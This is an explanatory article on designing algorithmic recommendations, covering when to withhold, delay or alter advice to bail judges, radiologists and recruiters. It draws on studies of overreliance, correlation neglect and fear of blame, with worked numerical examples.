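# When to withhold or alter algorithmic recommendations so that human–machine decisions improve

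## Recommendations, errors and the final human decision

An algorithmic recommendation is an action a computer program suggests to a person who makes the final decision. Pretrial officers in the United States see a risk assessment before they set bail, doctors work with clinical decision support, and hiring managers read pre-employment assessments. All of them may overrule the program. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that designers nevertheless tend to build and judge such programs as if every recommendation were carried out automatically.

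People respond to algorithmic recommendations in ways the designer did not plan, sometimes following wrong ones and ignoring correct ones. The recommendation that would be best if carried out automatically is therefore often not the one that leads to the best human decision, and in some cases people decide better with no recommendation.

### A judge, two mistakes and a threshold

At a first hearing, a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that turns nine factors, covering criminal history and age, into three risk scores. The scores estimate, in coarse levels, how likely the defendant is to miss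 a court date, commit a new crime and commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

Many systems output only a score, but people may still read it as advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) observe in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a doctor who sees a high predicted risk of a disease can take it as a recommendation to test. Which scores count as high depends on how serious the possible mistakes are.

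Their model simplifies the judge's choice to release or detention. Detention is the safe action, and it is a mistake if the defendant would have returned to court without offending. Call the cost of that mistake c_I. Release is the risky action, and it is a mistake if the defendant absconds or offends, at a cost of c_II. When the probability of a bad outcome is p, release costs p × c_II on average and detention costs (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal at the decision threshold:

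p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Suppose a court holds that a bad release does four times the harm of a needless detention. Then c_I = 1, c_II = 4 and the threshold is 0.2. For a defendant with a 15% risk, the expected harm is 0.6 from release and 0.85 from detention, so the judge should release. At 30%, the expected harm is 1.2 from release and 0.7 from detention, so the judge should detain, even though seven in ten such defendants would have caused no trouble. If both errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5 and the judge should release both defendants.

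Data cannot determine how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but that judgment can change whether the person or the machine looks better. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions were better than the formula's recommendations unless a bad outcome was counted as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

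### What the judge knows and the machine does not

Private information is information about a case that only the person or only the machine has. For example, a judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, add that the two may also differ in what they can infer from the same information. In one of their experiments, people estimated house prices with the help of a model. The people could see a photograph of the house, which the model could not, and the joint estimates were more accurate than those of either alone.

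A toy example from McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 paper quantifies this. The judge sees a number H and the machine receives a number M, both drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad exactly when H and M add up to 1 or more. If a wrongful detention carries a loss of 1 and a wrongful release a loss of 4, a judge acting alone should detain whenever H exceeds 0.2, for an average loss of 0.40 per case. A machine using M alone has the same average loss, while anyone who saw both numbers would make no errors.

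Suppose the machine can tell the judge only whether it recommends detention. The automation benchmark, meaning the rule that would be best if the machine's choice took effect directly, is to recommend detention when M exceeds 0.2. A judge who knows that rule and combines the recommendation flawlessly with H has an average loss of 0.27. If the machine instead recommends detention only when M exceeds 0.5, the loss falls to 0.20. This second rule would lose about 0.63 per case if it were automated, but it is better advice because it divides the cases evenly and so gives the judge more information. The best rule to automate is therefore the wrong one to recommend in this example, even though the judge has no biases.

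### Which errors people catch

Real decision-makers sometimes follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance, and sometimes reject right advice, which is called underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies that measure these failures, and warn that the rate at which people agree with a machine reveals neither. For example, a judge who would have released the defendant anyway agrees with a recommendation to release but has not relied on it. Compliance differs from both agreement and reliance. A judge complies in a given case if they would take whichever action the machine recommended, so that nothing they heard in court affects the decision.

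The usual aim is complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either alone. Whether they achieve this depends on how people handle disagreement with the machine. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered, saw the machine's answer, and then gave a final one. In the two studies below, one on knee MRI scans and one on endoscopy videos of ulcerative colitis, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time.

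| Clinician's first answer | Machine's answer | Knee MRI: finally right / cases | Colitis: finally right / cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 947 / 958 | 2,933 / 2,948 |
| right | wrong | 202 / 223 | 494 / 635 |
| wrong | right | 46 / 284 | 174 / 519 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 / 83 | 52 / 234 |
| All cases | | 1,196 / 1,548 (77%) | 3,653 / 4,336 (84%) |

The number of right final answers equals the number the machine got right, plus the machine errors that people correct, minus the right machine answers that people reject. The radiologists corrected 203 errors and rejected 249 right answers, so they were less accurate than the machine. The clinicians in the colitis study corrected 546 errors and rejected 360 right answers, so they were more accurate than the machine. They also scored slightly above the 83% they had achieved unaided.

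Campagner and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where the final answer always matches the judgment of the person and machine when they agree. Complementarity then holds exactly when the final answer is right more often than not both in disagreements where it follows the person and in those where it follows the machine. This condition does not include the machine's overall accuracy.

Using a formula to combine the two opinions does not solve the problem. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two parties whose probabilities are calibrated, so that three in ten of the cases rated at 30% turn out bad. They show that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. Guarantees are still possible when one party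 steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

Accuracy also treats all errors alike, which the court in the running case does not. If a needless detention costs 1 and a wrong release costs 4, a judge who overrides one wrong recommendation to release and three correct ones lowers the total cost, even though the judge's accuracy falls.

### How assisted people have done

*Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to count how often complementarity occurs. Its review, reprinted in Schemmer's *From Competition to Complementarity* (2023), covers experiments on AI systems that explain their outputs. It found 53 experiments, counting each treatment separately, that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the assisted person. The assisted person did best in 16. Later papers sometimes describe the 53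 as articles, but the review covered only 29 articles. All 16 successes came from two of them, one on text tasks and the other on guessing people's ages from photographs, so the evidence for complementarity was weaker than 16 out of 53 suggests. Assisted people beat unaided people much more often, in 59 of 63 experiments.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 screened. Each had to report the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of person and machine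 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. With only 34 effect sizes, that gain is indistinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Results differed even more by whether people or the machine performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

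One study in the collection shows the pattern with a machine that was 73% accurate on both tasks. People who spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone reached 69% with its help, still below the machine's own accuracy. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the machine's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Results varied enormously between experiments, however, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular court or clinic. The law may also require a human decision, even where the machine alone would be more accurate. In that case, the gain over the unaided person is the fairer measure.

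The remedies that researchers had studied most, explanations and displays of the machine's confidence, made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 studies, suggests that explanations may help when people also learn how their decisions turned out. A bail judge gets only part of that feedback, because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released.

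In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor to their 2024 meta-analysis that covers generative AI and used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. It draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. The results are similar to those from 2024. Human–AI combinations beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53 but fall short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experimenters still do not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, but this association comes from comparing different experiments, so it does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

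Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or online, but the Dane County trial tested real bail decisions. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half or so of about 1,900 cases. Randomisation let Ben-Michael and colleagues compare error rates with and without the advice, even though outcomes were missing for people who did not get a signature bond. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had, so the advice changed some decisions, but the rate of wrong decisions did not improve. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have offended. The pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that a judge who outperforms the machine should gain from its help, but this judge did not.

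Clinicians achieved complementarity in three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and the paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But most of the harm in those four studies came from underreliance. Clinicians gave up a right answer in about one in seven of the cases where the machine's advice was wrong, but kept a wrong answer in two-thirds of the cases where the advice was right, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer.

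### The designer's options

Improving the model is therefore only one way to improve the decisions. The designer of a court's system also chooses when the judge sees advice and what it contains. The simplest policy is to advise on every case. The designer can instead withhold advice, which means showing no recommendation or score in chosen cases even though the machine could produce one. The judge then makes an active decision. This may differ from the unassisted decision the same judge would make if no system existed, because the judge can infer something about the case from the lack of advice. In the toy example, withholding advice on the middle third of M cuts the flawless judge's loss to 0.13, provided the judge knows that no advice means M is in that third.

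A designer can also delay advice until the judge has recorded a first answer, as the clinical studies did, or change the advice, as the rule with a cut-off of 0.5 does. Finally, the court can let the algorithm decide some cases and leave the rest to judges. One way to divide the cases is triage, which sends each one to the algorithm or a judge, whichever seems likely to decide it better.

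## Why an informative recommendation can make a decision worse

A judge who makes the best use of a recommendation should do at least as well with it as without it, because the judge can always ignore it and decide as before. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument by defining the value of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it. That value cannot be negative, because ignoring the information gives a reduction of zero.

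The argument assumes that the judge interprets the recommendation correctly, shares the designer's aims, and works as hard on the case as before. Aims can differ, for example when a judge expects more blame for a bad release if the machine advised against it. But even when the aims are the same, a recommendation can do harm because people may misread it or stop examining the case themselves.

### What advice adds to what a person knows

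Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is what a flawless decision-maker would gain from the advice beyond what the person already knows. The penalty is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of the flawless ones. Splitting the effect of advice into these two parts is exact for squared error and a family of related loss functions. Advice makes decisions worse whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

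How much an AI adds to a person's decision can be very different from how useful it is alone. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 20%, the AI's flags are useless by themselves but valuable to the doctor. Conversely, an accurate AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to what the expert knows.

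### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study in detail a misuse called correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose 5% of defendants abscond or offend if released, and a past missed court date triples the odds. A judge who reads about the missed date in the file should raise the risk from 5% to 14%. The machine then reports a high risk, entirely because of the same missed date. If the judge treats this report as new evidence and triples the odds again, the risk appears to be 32%. That is above the 20% threshold from the running case, so the judge detains a defendant who should be released.

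How much harm this does depends on the overlap λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital, and the loss is the squared error. The person draws on a prior expectation μ₀, their own estimate H and the AI's estimate A. The precision of each source is one divided by the variance of its error. The three precisions are τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, and T is their sum.

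The person knows all three precisions but assumes that the errors in H and A are unrelated. The natural estimate is then an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (τ₀μ₀ + τ_H H + τ_A A) / T

The expected loss is the variance of this estimate's error. A source with precision τ has weight τ/T and error variance 1/τ, so it contributes (τ/T)² × 1/τ = τ/T². The three contributions add up to 1/T, which would be the whole loss if the sources really were independent. But the shared evidence makes the errors in H and A move together, with a covariance of λ/τ_H. That adds 2 × (τ_H/T) × (τ_A/T) × λ/τ_H, so the total is:

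loss with advice = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The person alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

In this example, the prior has precision 1, the person has precision 4, and the overlap is 0.8. The person's loss without advice is 1/5, or 0.200. The table shows what happens as the AI improves.

| AI precision | AI alone | Person with advice, neglecting overlap | Person with advice, using it flawlessly | Lowest actual loss |
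|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.198 | person alone |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.195 | person alone |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.191 | tie: person with or without advice |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.184 | person with advice |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 | AI alone |

When the AI's precision, x, is 2, a user who combined the evidence perfectly would cut the loss by 0.005, but double counting adds 0.013, so advice raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.208. Advice hurts when 1/(5 + x) + 1.6x/(5 + x)² is greater than 1/5, or x < 3. The AI alone does better than the assisted person when 1.6x(1 + x) exceeds 4(5 + x), which happens above about x = 4.36. Giving the person advice is therefore the best option only when x is between 3 and about 4.36. The example ends at x = 5 because four-fifths of the AI's evidence then equals all of the person's evidence. The harm is modest, since advice never raises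 the loss by more than 6% here.

Three patterns follow from the general formulas, depending on the overlap:

- Below one half, even a weak AI helps, because more of its evidence is new than old. The person should have advice until the AI is good enough to decide alone.
- Between one half and an upper limit, which is 0.9 in the example, a weak AI does harm, a better one helps, and a still better one should take over.
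- Above the upper limit, the person with advice is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than the person, and the AI should decide after that.

If there is evidence that the AI can never obtain, automation may not be the best option even if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable under these two conditions. Suppose that a quarter of the person's evidence in the example comes from talking to the patient and is unavailable to the AI. The AI can then have at most 3 of the person's 4 units of evidence. With an overlap of 0.8, its precision cannot exceed 3 / 0.8 = 3.75, which is below the 4.36 needed for automation. The person with advice would remain the best option however well the AI used the records available to it.

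The model also leaves out much of what matters in court. A judge chooses between two actions, and one kind of mistake is worse than the other, whereas the model's loss grows smoothly with the size of the error. The person in the model knows exactly how good the AI is, which rules out general distrust and excessive trust. Amin and colleagues list overconfidence, aversion to algorithms and learning over time as extensions. Nobody has yet measured λ for a real task in the way the model requires. The comparison also averages over all cases, so it can help a designer decide whether to deploy a system, but not which individual recommendations to withhold.

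### Radiologists with an AI more accurate than most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals interpret advice correctly. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a research model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical history. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

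Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four experimental conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore compare how the same person judged the same X-ray with and without advice. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists and treated the result as the correct answer.

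The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Radiologists did better with the predictions when the AI's probability for a finding was near zero, and worse when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent less accurate. If radiologists had interpreted the predictions correctly, their average accuracy would not have fallen in any of these groups.

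To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted an equation for how a radiologist's odds change:

log-odds with advice = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without advice)

To use the advice correctly, the radiologists would need b and d both to equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI far too little weight. For example, a prediction that they took to favour disease by ten to one would have multiplied their odds by only 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect.

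An informative recommendation can make a decision worse when people ignore how the AI's prediction relates to what they have already seen. The paper calls this error signal dependence neglect, a broader form of correlation neglect. Underweighting the prediction cannot explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who gives full weight to their own judgment but too little to the AI adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision that changes should have changed.

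This error can shift people's confidence in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain lung abnormality and the AI gives a probability of 35%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the abnormality. But a radiologist who has noticed a striking white patch would expect the AI to give 80% if the patch were real disease, so 35% is a reason for doubt. If the radiologist compares the 35% only with the usual 20%, they become more confident when they should become less confident.

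To check this account, the researchers sorted the readings by how neglecting the dependence would push the radiologist. In 22.5% of readings it would push the wrong way, and the average error rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1% it would push the right way without going too far, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the rest it would push the right way but perhaps too far, and the average error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out.

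The researchers then worked out who should decide each case once the AI's prediction is known, counting $10 for a radiologist's time. From the follow-up decisions, they estimated that the typical radiologist considered a needless follow-up half as bad as a missed finding, which implies ordering a follow-up when the probability of a finding exceeds one third. For airspace opacity, an abnormal white area in the lungs, the best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when missed findings were given extremely heavy weight, radiologists were involved in only 51% of cases and usually did not see the AI's prediction. Where seeing the prediction improved their assessments, the AI alone still did better.

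These results reflect how people used the advice, since the radiologist's opinion and the AI's together contained useful information. A flawless combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, and users who combined them flawlessly would have received advice in many more cases.

The average result also depends on which findings are included. Agarwal and colleagues focus on two broad categories of abnormality. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the same data for 15 findings and reports an accuracy of 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were initially less accurate or if their confidence better matched their accuracy. Martin counts a finding as diagnosed when its probability exceeds one half, although the radiologists' own decisions implied a lower threshold.

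The psychological explanation is less certain than the effects on performance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate, from photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then said which side of 21 was more likely, and participants could revise their estimates. Those whose first estimate was above about 62% did not change it, on average, when the AI agreed with them. Someone who started at 70% and treated the AI's answer as independent evidence would have gone to 87%. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident belief.

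An equation like the one fitted to the radiologists captured 42% of the predictable variation in these answers. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under that rule, people keep their belief if it already agrees with the AI, and otherwise move about halfway towards 50%. Double counting may therefore be uncommon when an AI gives only a verdict, but the radiologists saw probabilities, which people may treat differently. The conclusion about who should decide each X-ray comes from measured performance, not from the equation.

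Experience may change how people respond to recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have begun to check it less carefully.

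### Recruiters who put in less effort

The remaining premise, that people work as hard with advice as without it, can also be false. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either accept the AI's answer or study the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose the recruiter would accept up to a 10% risk of error to avoid that effort. With a useless AI, the recruiter studies every application and makes no mistakes. With an AI whose answers are 95% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts them without studying the applications, and accuracy falls to 95%.

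The recruiter in this example behaves sensibly and is better off with the AI. The employer also gains if it counts the time saved, and loses only if it cares about mistakes alone. A designer therefore has to decide whether saving human effort is a benefit before concluding that reduced effort is a failure.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They judged only whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters received either no AI or one of three AIs, which were about 75%, about 85% and nearly 100% accurate. Recruiters learned their AI's accuracy from the instructions and practised with feedback before assessing the 32 applications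 that counted.

The table gives the average for recruiters without AI and adds the estimated effect of each AI. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it and ranges from 1 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely right).

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
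| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Nearly 100% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters spent much longer on each application with the 75%-accurate AI than with the 85%-accurate one, and followed its recommendations less often. The other measure of effort, the number of sections they opened in each application, did not differ significantly, and neither did their accuracy (p = 0.52). The difference in scores was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The more accurate AI therefore brought no measurable improvement in the recruiters' decisions, but neither AI made their decisions worse than having no AI.

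Accuracy was slightly higher among recruiters with the high-quality AI than among those with no AI, but popular accounts have claimed the opposite. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those without AI. The study remains influential, and the HBS AI Institute at Harvard presents it as part of its foundational research.

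Collins also points out that the AI that was 85% accurate would have done better without the recruiters, who overrode it often enough to bring accuracy down to 74%. They rejected many more right recommendations than they corrected wrong ones. So did users of the almost perfect AI, who got 15% of their decisions wrong even though they knew it was right more than 99% of the time. Paying closer attention would have helped these recruiters only if it also made them better at choosing when to disagree.

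Besides stating different accuracies, the instructions said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the percentages, though the study cannot separate their effects. If the wording did matter more, a more cautious description of the better AI might keep people attentive without making its advice worse.

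Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI to experienced recruiters, whose scores rose by 0.29 with its help, compared with 0.12 for the less experienced. The gap is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Collins doubts that the accuracy results would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. Experiments on fact-checking have also found that people make less effort when an AI is confident.

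## When overruling the machine carries a personal cost

The radiologists and recruiters in those experiments risked little by disagreeing with the machine. A judge who releases a defendant against its advice risks more, because if the defendant then commits a crime, there will be a record that the machine recommended detention. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation by assuming recommendation dependence, which means that the decision-maker personally suffers more for an error that went against the recommendation. This added penalty makes decisions worse even if the judge interprets every recommendation perfectly.

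### The court's losses and the judge's

The model has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a rule that turns the machine's information into a recommendation to detain or release.
2. A case arrives. The judge and the machine share some facts, such as the defendant's record, and each also has private information.
3. The judge sees the recommendation and decides.
4. The outcome follows, and the court and the judge each bear a loss.

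The judge knows the designer's rule and how the judge's and the machine's information relate to outcomes. An error causes the court a loss of c_I or c_II, as before. The judge bears the same loss, plus Δ_I for a needless detention when the machine recommended release, or Δ_II for a bad release when the machine recommended detention.

| If released, the defendant would | Decision | Court's loss | Judge's loss after "detain" | Judge's loss after "release" |
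|---|---|---|---|---|
| behave | detain | c_I | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| behave | release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| offend or abscond | detain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| offend or abscond | release | c_II | c_II + Δ_II | c_II |

The court's decision threshold is still c_I / (c_I + c_II), but the judge uses one of two others:

after "detain": c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

after "release": (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

In the running case, c_I is 1, c_II is 4 and the court's threshold is 20%. If Δ_I is 1 and Δ_II is 4, the judge's threshold falls to 11% after a recommendation to detain and rises to 33% after a recommendation to release. Suppose the judge considers all the evidence, including the recommendation, and puts a defendant's risk at 15%. The court would want the defendant released, but the judge detains if the machine recommended detention. At 30%, the court would want detention, but the judge releases if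 the machine recommended release.

For any given rule, larger extra costs make the judge follow the recommendation more often and can only raise the court's loss. The judge still overrules advice that is certainly wrong, because the extra costs apply only to errors. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed cost for overruling the machine, whatever the outcome. If this cost is 1 or more, the judge in the running case would detain a defendant known to be harmless when the machine recommends detention.

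### Fear of blame and loss aversion

Fear of blame is one motive for recommendation dependence. A doctor facing a malpractice suit has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can defend a bad hire more easily if the pre-employment assessment was favourable. Decision-makers usually fear one type of error more than the other. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but seldom leads to a lawsuit, and nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Δ_II is therefore likely to be much larger than Δ_I.

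The other motive is loss aversion. In prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the reference point is the outcome the judge would have got by following the recommendation. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the judge behaves exactly as if Δ_I were (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II were (λ − 1) × c_II. The thresholds of 11% and 33% above correspond to a λ of 2. This motive also makes Δ_II the larger cost whenever bad releases are the more serious error.

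Fear of blame and loss aversion call for different remedies. A change in the law or audit policy could reduce the fear of blame, but a loss-averse judge would hesitate to overrule the machine even if nobody reviewed the decision.

### The cost of fear in the toy example

In the toy example from the first section, the judge sees a number H and the machine a number M, both drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad when they add up to 1 or more. McLaughlin and Spiess use this example to show how recommendation dependence changes the best rule. Suppose now that both kinds of error carry a loss of 1. A judge without advice detains when H exceeds 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.25.

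Suppose the machine recommends detention when M exceeds 0.5 and release otherwise. A judge who is not afraid to overrule it detains against a release recommendation only if H is above 0.75, and releases against a detention recommendation only if H is below 0.25. The average loss falls to 0.125.

Adding a penalty, Δ_II, for bad releases against advice raises the loss, even with Δ_I still at zero. If Δ_II is 2, the judge releases after "detain" only when H is below 0.125, and the loss is 0.141. If Δ_II is unlimited, the judge detains everyone the machine flags, a quarter of them needlessly, and the loss is 0.1875. The judge's private information then has no effect on half of all cases.

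The designer can respond by recommending detention less often. Raising the cut-off from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the loss to 0.167. The recommendation to release now covers some riskier defendants, so the judge is more careful after receiving it and detains when H exceeds 0.67 instead of 0.75. This change sacrifices some accuracy, but there are fewer cases in which the judge follows the recommendation only for fear of overruling it.

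A rule with a neutral option does better. The machine recommends release when M is at most 0.4, detention when M exceeds 0.8, and neither in between. If making no recommendation adds no penalty, the loss falls to 0.10. The table compares these rules for judges with different fears.

| What the judge receives | No fear of overruling | Never releases against advice | Never overrules in either direction |
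|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| "Detain" if M exceeds 1/2, otherwise "release" | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Best rule with two recommendations | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Best rule with a neutral option | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

Adding the neutral option to the best two-way rule saves 0.042 for the judge with no fear, because three messages carry more information than two. It saves 0.067 for the judge who never releases against advice and 0.125 for the one who never overrules, because it also lets them use what they know in the middle cases.

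McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that the machine should give recommendations less often when people follow them too much. The proof covers small extra costs and assumes some regularity in how information relates to outcomes. They mention unusual cases in which the best cut-off moves the other way.

### When any recommendation is worse than none

In the last column of the table, the best two-way rule does no better than giving no advice, and it would do worse if the judge had better information than the machine. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease, the doctor alone is right 90% of the time, and the machine is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Both kinds of error cost 1. If the doctor is confident that a patient is healthy and the machine recommends treatment, the chance of disease is one in seven, so the doctor should ignore the advice. But once the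 extra costs exceed 5, the doctor always follows the machine's advice, and the error rate rises from 10% to 40%.

If the extra costs are large enough, a doctor who is never certain will never overrule the machine, and changing the recommendation cannot solve the problem. The final decision can then be no better than the machine's own information allows. This happens only if both extra costs are large. If the doctor feared only the blame for withholding treatment against advice, the designer could recommend no treatment for everyone. The recommendation would then contain no information, and the doctor could overrule it at no extra cost, so the doctor would decide as if the machine did not exist.

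McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a neutral option that carries no blame is available, the designer can always do at least as well as the better of the person alone and the machine alone. If the machine always stays silent, the person decides as they would alone. If it instead recommends what it would do if it were in charge, a person who fears blame overrules it only on very strong evidence, so those overrulings reduce the expected loss. The argument does not require independent information, but it does require the person to interpret the advice correctly.

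A designer who does not know how strongly the judge fears overruling the machine can choose a rule that limits the worst-case loss. In the toy example with equal error costs, automatic detention beats the unassisted judge when M exceeds 0.75, and automatic release does so when M is below 0.25. If the machine gives advice only in those cases, the loss ranges from 0.094 for a judge with no fear of overruling to 0.125 for one who always complies. No other pair of cut-offs has a smaller worst-case loss, because 0.125 is the lowest loss possible with a judge who always complies. If the machine always gives advice, with a cut-off of 0.5, the loss ranges from 0.125 to 0.25. The designer can therefore use the selective rule without estimating Δ, but has to know how people decide without advice, a requirement central to the same authors' 2024 framework.

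### Hiding middling risk scores

When a system shows only a risk score, the designer cannot change the implied recommendation without changing the score, but can hide some scores. Unlike adding a neutral option to a two-way recommendation, hiding scores removes information, so it could only harm a judge who did not fear overruling the machine.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, H and M are again uniform, but the probability of a bad outcome is now their average, so the machine's score ranges from 25% to 75%. Both types of error carry a loss of 1, and the judge treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain.

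Suppose a defendant has a score of 51% and an H of 0.2. Together these imply a risk of 36%, so the judge should release the defendant. A judge who fears overruling the machine may detain instead, even though a score of 51% is almost no evidence about which action is better. If the score is hidden and the judge knows that hidden scores average 50%, the judge estimates the risk at 35% and releases the defendant.

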